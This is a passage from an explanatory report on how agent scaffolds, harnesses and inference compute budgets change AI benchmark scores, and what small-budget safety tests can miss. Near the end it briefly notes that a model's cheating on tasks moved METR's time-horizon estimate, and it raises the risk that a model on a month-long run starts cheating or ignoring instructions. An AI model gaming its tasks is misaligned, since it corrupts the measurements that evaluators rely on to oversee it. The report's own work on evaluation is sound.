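| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.6% | 72.8% | 6.2 points | 19% |

The gap shrank by two-thirds, but part of that was inevitable, because a model that solves most of the issues leaves less for a scaffold to fix. The decline is much smaller in the last column, which adjusts for this. Both scaffolds may also have changed between the two sets of tests. The newer model doubled SWE-agent's score, a bigger difference than changing the scaffold made.

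Mini-SWE-agent's developers reported that it scored about 65% with Sonnet 4, nearly as much as SWE-agent, which they had spent more than a year building. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) reports 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, almost exactly what Wong and colleagues' much more elaborate scaffold achieved with Sonnet 4. A better model can therefore make up for a very plain scaffold, though Gemini 3 Pro might have done even better with an elaborate one.

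*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that scaffolds that strong models wrote for weaker ones helped most where the weaker model still made errors the scaffolds could correct.

### The 0.7-point lead on SWE-bench Pro

Wong and colleagues, at Meta and Harvard, built the Confucius Code Agent to keep a model working well through long sessions on large software projects. It summarises earlier work, stores notes in files, and uses editing tools that another agent improved by repeated testing. For example, when an edit doesn't match the file's text, the tool shows the closest match and how to correct the edit.

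They tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks:

| Model | Other scaffold | Score with other scaffold | Score with Confucius | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | 42.7% | 45.5% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 43.6% | 52.7% | 9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 52.0% | 54.3% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's own | 56.0% | 59.0% | 3.0 points |

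Wong and colleagues emphasise that Sonnet 4.5 in their scaffold scored 52.7%, while the stronger Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's scaffold scored 52.0%, a difference of about five tasks. If two equally good systems get different results on just 50 tasks in a single run, one will typically finish about seven tasks ahead by luck. Wong and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but they took the Opus score from Anthropic's report, so the two systems may have differed in more than their scaffolds.

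OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks, or about 219, are broken, and a difference of five tasks could easily come from those. Even if both systems failed every broken task, the lead on the remaining tasks would be only one percentage point. So the result shows that a good scaffold brought Sonnet 4.5 roughly level with Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, but not that Sonnet moved ahead.

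The 9.1-point gain for Sonnet 4.5 is much better evidence, since it means about 67 more tasks solved with the same model. The gain was also larger than Sonnet 4's, so the scaffold helped the newer model more. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.9 points higher than Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent but 7.2 points higher in Confucius, so testing the two models only in SWE-agent would have missed most of the improvement.

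Some parts of the scaffold stayed more useful than others as models improved. On 100 tasks, context management (the summaries and stored notes) added 6.6 points for Sonnet 4 but only 0.6 for Sonnet 4.5. Better tools added 7 points for Sonnet 4.5. However, Wong and colleagues left out tasks that the agent failed to finish without context management, often because it had run out of context. The experiment probably understates the benefit of context management for both models, because it should help most on those tasks.

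One form of context management can also replace another. BestHub's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development* reports that Anthropic's models could rely on automatic compaction once they no longer needed context resets.

### Planning prompts and fixed roles

Among scaffolds, prompts that tell a model how to think have most clearly become less useful as models improved. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested "Sculpting", a prompt with strict rules meant to prevent common-sense mistakes in school maths problems. It helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 scored lower with it (94.00%) than with a simpler prompt (96.36%). The paper attributes this reversal to GPT-5 taking the rules too literally.

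Mollick's group at the Wharton School studied another popular kind of prompt, which tells the model to act like an expert. According to Knowledge at Wharton, these prompts didn't consistently improve six models' answers to graduate-level questions and sometimes made them worse. This weakens the case for spending time on such prompts now, but it doesn't establish that they have become less useful, because the study doesn't show that they used to help.

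Johan Land, an independent researcher, ran into a similar problem with planning instructions while building a system for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), he describes telling models to identify the objects, then describe the transformation, then apply it. The more detailed his instructions were, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. He suspects that models devoted their reasoning to following the template, and that copies using the same template tended to make the same mistake. He observed this during development and gives no scores, so it is weaker evidence than the GPT-5 comparison.

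Workflows with separate roles have a better record. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds on general-assistant questions that can require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest, the model alternated between thinking and acting. In another, it wrote a whole plan before starting. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

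The results contradicted him. After he excluded runs affected by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. But it was only 6 points for GPT-5.5, so not all strong models show large gaps.

Starace had also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so the outside planner may have done work that these models would normally do in their own chain of thought. The simple scaffold also had different tools, including a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had. The 28-point difference shows that scaffolds can still change a strong model's score a lot, but it's unclear how much of the difference came from planning.

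Whether a workflow is compulsory can also matter. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents had to find better ways to select training data. Agents with optional guidance mentioned more sophisticated methods but mostly kept trying easy ones, such as filtering texts by length. A binding research protocol changed what the agents tried and led to larger breakthroughs. So an agent may know about a useful step and still skip it unless the scaffold requires it.

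Anthropic removed the sprints from its harness for building applications but kept the evaluator. BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Harness Keeps Long‑Running AI Agents on Track* gives an example in which Opus 4.6 worked continuously for about four hours on music-production software. The evaluator then found that some audio controls were incomplete and users couldn't drag segments along the timeline.

### ARC-AGI-2 from Land's ensemble to GPT-5.6 Sol

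Land's finished system used a lot of search. For each puzzle, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced up to 29 candidate answers. The models produced some from a text version of the grids, some from pictures, and others by writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind every candidate and chose two answers, the number the test allows.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, announced the system's result on 3 February 2026. These were some of the scores on the leaderboard that day:

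| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's ensemble | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 43.3% | $1.39 |

The ensemble scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and cost about 20 times as much. Land thinks failed calls to OpenAI's servers inflated the bill, and his own run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle. He describes the Gemini 3 Pro entry as a standalone model, although the leaderboard lists it as a refinement system from another company, Poetiq.

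The judges did better than a majority vote would have. On the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, they solved seven that a vote would have missed. For one grid, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer and 8 gave another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. Judging accounted for 13% of the total cost. On 17 grids, though, the judges passed over a correct candidate.

Days after the announcement, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July. Both products use search when they answer, so these scores don't show bare models beating a scaffold. Google describes Deep Think as a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel, and its preview had cost twice as much per puzzle as Land's ensemble.

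GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model, so it can try out ideas in its chain of thought. The effort setting can considerably change such a model's score. GPT-5.2, for example, gained almost ten points when its setting went from high to extra-high. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 92.5% therefore shows that a high score no longer required Land's outside ensemble, but it doesn't show that inference-time search was unnecessary.

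The newer models probably needed less search than Land's ensemble. He says models released after his submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. But he submitted his system on 15 December 2025, so its official score reflects the models available then. He expects the same method to score higher with stronger models, but with a smaller lead over the best single model. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 92.5%, so an ensemble built on it could lead it by at most 7.5 points on this test.

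### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

ARC-AGI-3 uses small games instead of puzzles, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it wins. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to shorten the history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

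OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI's did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the hidden games, with the approximate cost of each full run:

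| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both use "max". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

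The adapter's two features contain no knowledge of the games. They help the model use what it has already worked out, and OpenAI trains its models to work with both. Arguably, therefore, the adapter removes a limit imposed by the standard harness rather than making up for a weakness in the model. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface and leaves the model to decide what to remember.

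The better model still made a large difference. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Some press reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. Astra partly made up for the limited memory by writing very compact notes, with its own shorthand for objects, controls and planned moves. It still gained more from the better memory than Sol did (36 points versus 25), though the two gains were measured on different sets of games.

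A harness designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can also still help. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built a general agent on Codex and compared it with one specialised for these games. The specialised agent did better, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov then added a script that restarted the game after each loss, instead of leaving that decision to the general agent. This closed about 34–60% of the gap. The agent already had instructions for restarting, so the script helped by ensuring that the restart happened rather than by adding information.

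Another of Rodionov's changes encouraged the agent to stop and report when it was stuck. A program then reminded it of the goal and let it continue. This raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and effort, but had small, mixed effects on command-line tasks. Token use rose along with the scores, so some of the gains may have come from extra reasoning rather than better organisation. In his earlier studies, a better model or more reasoning had often helped more than changing the scaffold.

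Elaborate scaffolds don't always help weaker models either. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, based on a template for OpenAI's smaller open model GPT-OSS-120B, got its best score with all its extra scaffolding turned off.

Astra can also build some of the scaffold itself. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, it could write and run code while playing. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved. Another of its scripts checked its predictions against what happened in the game. No engineer designed this planning loop for that maze, and the harness only had to provide a place to run the code.

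### Training with a scaffold and working without it

The most direct way to test whether a model has absorbed a scaffold is to train the model with it and then take it away. *AutoScaffold* (2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Without the scaffold, the model succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

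Whether the model learned to work without the scaffold depended on how the scaffold was used in training. With a fixed scaffold made from a published collection of skills, success fell to 78.6%, lower than with no scaffold. Giving the model help every time also led to lower success than training without a scaffold, because the model never practised working alone. The model was small and its environment simple, so these figures may not carry over to larger systems.

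The evidence for each kind of component is as follows:

| Component | Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Strict rules helped GPT-4o but hurt GPT-5 (*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*); detailed instructions hurt on hard puzzles (Land) | Decline |
| Role workflow | Opus 4.6 no longer needed sprints (BestHub); planning scaffolds helped Opus 4.7 with reasoning off and different tools (Starace) | Mixed, with some absorption likely |
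| Context management | Worth 6.6 points for Sonnet 4 and 0.6 for Sonnet 4.5 (Wong and colleagues); worth 36 points for Astra at maximum effort (ARC Prize) | Persistence, though particular versions become obsolete |
| Sampling | An ensemble of up to 29 candidates led ARC-AGI-2 (Land), then lost its lead to Deep Think and GPT-5.6 Sol | Partial absorption into products and chains of thought |
| Verification | Judges beat a majority vote (Land); an evaluator still found faults in Opus 4.6's work (BestHub) | Persistence on hard tasks |

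The evidence on verification comes from single generations of models. To find out whether the benefit of verification is shrinking, researchers would have to run the same judges or evaluator on the work of several successive models.

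## How far extra inference compute pays, and what that means for safety tests

A scaffold that keeps a model working for days is worth running only if the results keep improving. Evaluators can check this by recording a model's score at increasing compute budgets. This matters for safety tests as well as for products, because a model that fails at a dangerous task with a small budget may succeed with a large one.

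### Reading a curve of score against compute

The horizontal axis shows the budget in tokens, dollars or hours, and each equal step usually multiplies it by ten. The vertical axis shows the score, such as the share of tasks solved. The slope is then the number of points gained from each tenfold increase, and a plateau is a stretch where more compute adds almost nothing. Take two invented models:

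| Budget in tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 35% |
| 10 million | 42% | 50% |
| 100 million | 42% | 65% |

Model A leads by 5 points in a test at 1 million tokens, but model B leads by 23 in a test at 100 million. Neither test alone shows that A has stopped improving, or that B gains 15 points from every tenfold increase in tokens and may have more to gain. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, according to *More compute, more capability* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models.

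Noam Brown said on the No Priors podcast that GPT-5.5 was well ahead of GPT-5.4 at equal thinking time. He said GPT-5.4 had spent much longer thinking to get its published scores, so GPT-5.5's were only a few points higher on some benchmarks. For a few hours after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, people doubted that it was much better.

### AISI's measurements

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's most systematic test of this kind. The test used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Its five benchmarks covered command-line work (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions across many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench).

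All six models used the same plain scaffold, which included compaction and allowed up to 999 answers per run. Each model made ten runs at every task. In five, it received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, the answer's score), and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. A run ended when the model ran out of tokens or kept repeating the same answer. Runs with feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer.

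McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each benchmark's typical budget with the score at their own, larger one. The last column below divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
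| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem to have risen by almost nothing, but the token budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times as many tokens added a third of a point. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the gain amounts to about one and a half of the test's 12 problems. The gains there also varied widely between models.

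These curves count a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model went on to submit a wrong one, so the scores are closer to coverage than to what a user would receive. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

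Feedback also helped a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting further answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Part of the benefit of a larger budget on that test therefore depends on having an answer key.

### Whether newer models gain more

AISI's cybersecurity tests give the clearest evidence that models keep improving with larger token budgets. The tests include 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden code. All ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best current models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

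Models also seem to be improving faster when they are tested with a larger token budget. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

AISI has a plausible explanation. For each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An older model would probably have failed those tasks anyway, so the limit hides more of what a newer model can do.

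One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The test gives credit for each of 32 steps, and two models' scores leveled off within 100 million tokens, probably for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while the much newer Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A plateau can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has few steps left to complete.

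McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. Newer models solved more tasks on all five benchmarks and the capture-the-flag set, and solved those tasks more reliably on every set except HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens on four of the six sets, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks.

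McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across ten short runs, instead of spending it all on one long run, tended to help newer models less. This pattern appeared on all five benchmarks, though six models are too few to be sure of a trend. They counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs solved 61% of the questions and the single run solved 42%. On FrontierMath, the difference was only 3 points on average, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

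Stronger models seem to gain more from extra compute when they can use it to continue a long piece of work, but less when they use it for fresh attempts.

### Open problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI systems have recently solved several. News of a solution doesn't show how often the same system failed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi says OpenAI had the model try "a bunch of open math problems" and it solved ten. The success rate would be very different if it tried twelve problems than if it tried a thousand.

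Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark with a fixed set of 68 problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a proof checker. It gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. If Astra used its full budget on every problem, the whole test cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution.

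According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, so many of the problems Astra missed were solvable. That count includes solutions by people without AI, so it doesn't show what a larger budget would have achieved. The official score was measured at only one budget, so we can't tell from it whether Astra would have solved two problems or twenty at $3,000 per problem.

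### What limits the returns

A model's training limits how much it can gain from running longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a model with ten times as much training compute reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to the ratio Jones found in Hex. But past a certain point, more tokens no longer helped the model with less training, so extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only within a range.

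Extra inference compute can't supply missing information, such as the result of a blood test that nobody has done. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. HealthBench may be an example of the latter, since the models had no tools there and either knew the relevant medicine or didn't. McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as the grading or the scaffold.

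At 100 tokens a second, a model takes almost 12 days to write 100 million tokens, though AISI's token budgets also count text the model reads, which it processes faster. Brown told No Priors that letting a model think for a week makes benchmark results look great but isn't very practical, because the user has to wait. He finds that people work best in quick exchanges with a model. A mathematician working on a famous open problem might be happy to wait a month, while a programmer fixing a bug would rather get a decent answer now and correct it.

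**Cost.** The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a completed task. In a July 2026 note on measures of AI ability, METR cites a better one:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / chance of success

If an attempt costs $2 and works a quarter of the time, a completed task costs $8 on average. A newer model that costs $3 per attempt and works three-quarters of the time brings this down to $4. These averages assume that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a success.

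People disagree about whether this price is falling. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year. METR quotes a more cautious finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that any fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, but the best available performance keeps requiring more spending.

These claims are compatible because they concern different tasks. The price of a task that last year's models could already do is probably falling quickly. But customers keep moving to harder tasks, and on two of the hardest benchmarks in AISI's study, newer models did not clearly use fewer tokens. A company's bill could therefore rise even if every job it gave its agents last year has become cheaper.

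### What a test at a small budget can miss

AI developers usually test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, before they decide how to release it. Their written policies for this are called responsible scaling policies or preparedness frameworks. Brown says that most of these policies don't properly address how much compute the tests should use. This hardly mattered with GPT-3, but today the same model can do much more when it is given more compute.

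According to Brown's Stanford lecture, safety tests typically spend less than $100 on running a model, while a government attacker could easily spend $10 million, more than 100,000 times as much. Tests with small budgets can miss what a model can do. In AISI's simulated network attack, an evaluator who stopped every run at 20 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack, although some could with more tokens.

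Limiting how much each user can spend doesn't fully solve the problem. The Transcript Desk's interview with Brown includes the example of a developer who caps a model at $10 of inference. Someone who builds a scaffold that combines many queries can still spend $1,000, and effectively has a more capable model than the one the developer released. A spending limit therefore has to cover everything a person does with the model, across all of their sessions and accounts. Even then, it wouldn't stop a thief who has copied the model's parameters.

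The thief would still need chips to run the model. Brown argues that computing capacity has become more important relative to the parameters, though he still thinks protecting the parameters "matters enormously". A government with a data centre could get much better results from the same stolen model than a criminal with one rented server.

Cheap tests are still useful. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end of the curve shows what attackers with little money could do, while the high end shows what well-funded attackers could do. If prices fall as fast as Brown suggests, a test that spends $1 million today would also show what many people may be able to afford in a year or two, which would give developers time to prepare.

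### Proposals for measuring ability

In his 2026 conference talk, Brown's main proposals were that developers should publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and that their safety policies should account for realistic use at high compute. He accepts a fixed compute budget instead of a full curve, as long as the developer sets it explicitly. He no longer thinks it practical to run a model until its score stops rising, because on some benchmarks that now takes weeks.

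For budgets too large to test, Brown suggests measuring how the score rises at smaller budgets and extrapolating. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks at $10 per task and 30% at $100. Those two results fit several trends. At $10 million per task, the model would complete 80% if every tenfold increase added another 10 points, 65% if each increase beyond $100 added only 7, and 40% if the first trend held up to $1,000 and the score then stopped rising.

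Brown himself says there has been little research on such projections, and AISI lists it as an open question whether evaluators can estimate performance at large budgets from cheaper runs. In their work on repeated sampling, Kazdan and colleagues found that extending a straight line often predicted coverage badly. Performance on a single dangerous task is even harder to predict, because a model may fail the task every time until the budget is large enough. Partial credit can help. In AISI's 32-step network attack, an evaluator can see a model completing more of the steps before it first reaches the end.

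METR's note sets out several measures without recommending one for every purpose. These are some of them:

| Measure | What it reports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The score for a set budget, such as $100 | The score is still rising at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | The score once more spending adds very little | The curve has no plateau |
| Spending at a fixed score | The least money needed to reach that score | The model never reaches it |
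| Returns to spending | How quickly the score rises with spending | The curve has no consistent slope |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money | The agent does better at every budget |

Suppose an agent can make a program 20% faster for $100 and 30% faster for $10,000, while a human engineer can make it 5% faster for $100 and 60% faster for $10,000. The agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which the money is better spent on the engineer, is somewhere between those two amounts. METR thinks most tasks today look like this, with agents ahead at low spending and people catching up as spending rises.

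For safety tests, the spending needed to reach a fixed score may be the most useful of these measures. It shows how much a dangerous ability costs, which a developer can compare with what different attackers could afford. If a model fails at every budget tested, the developer learns only that the ability costs more than the largest budget.

METR also warns that the way an evaluator measures a curve can change it. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. McFadyen and colleagues took the scores for every budget from the same long runs. If a model would have worked faster under a tight limit, their curves understate its ability at small budgets and exaggerate the benefit of large ones. Even with a full curve, evaluators still have to decide how to treat cheating, a choice that moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to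 over 270.

### Testing a run that lasts a month

An evaluator can't speed up a long run, even with unlimited money. In his lecture, Brown imagines a model that works on a task for months, and asks how anyone could know what it will be able to do, or how it will behave, after the first month. The only way to be sure is to run it for a month. Running thirty copies for a day each would use as much compute, but it wouldn't show what the model does after the first day.

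A projected score is even less useful for predicting behaviour. It might indicate how many tasks a model will complete in a month, but not whether the model will start cheating in the third week or ignore an instruction after summarising it badly several times.

Developers now release models faster than such tests could finish. Sarah Guo, who interviewed Brown for No Priors, said that new models sometimes arrive within weeks or days of each other. At a conference panel in July, Brown said that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it, according to The Information. He was talking about models that can work for weeks or indefinitely on tasks such as drug discovery.

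AISI is trying to reduce the problem by working out "minimum informative budgets". It treats a test as informative only once raising the budget no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. For the newest models on the hardest tasks, reaching that point may take a larger budget than AISI can afford. A developer would then have to delay the release until a long test ends, or release the model while the test is still running.
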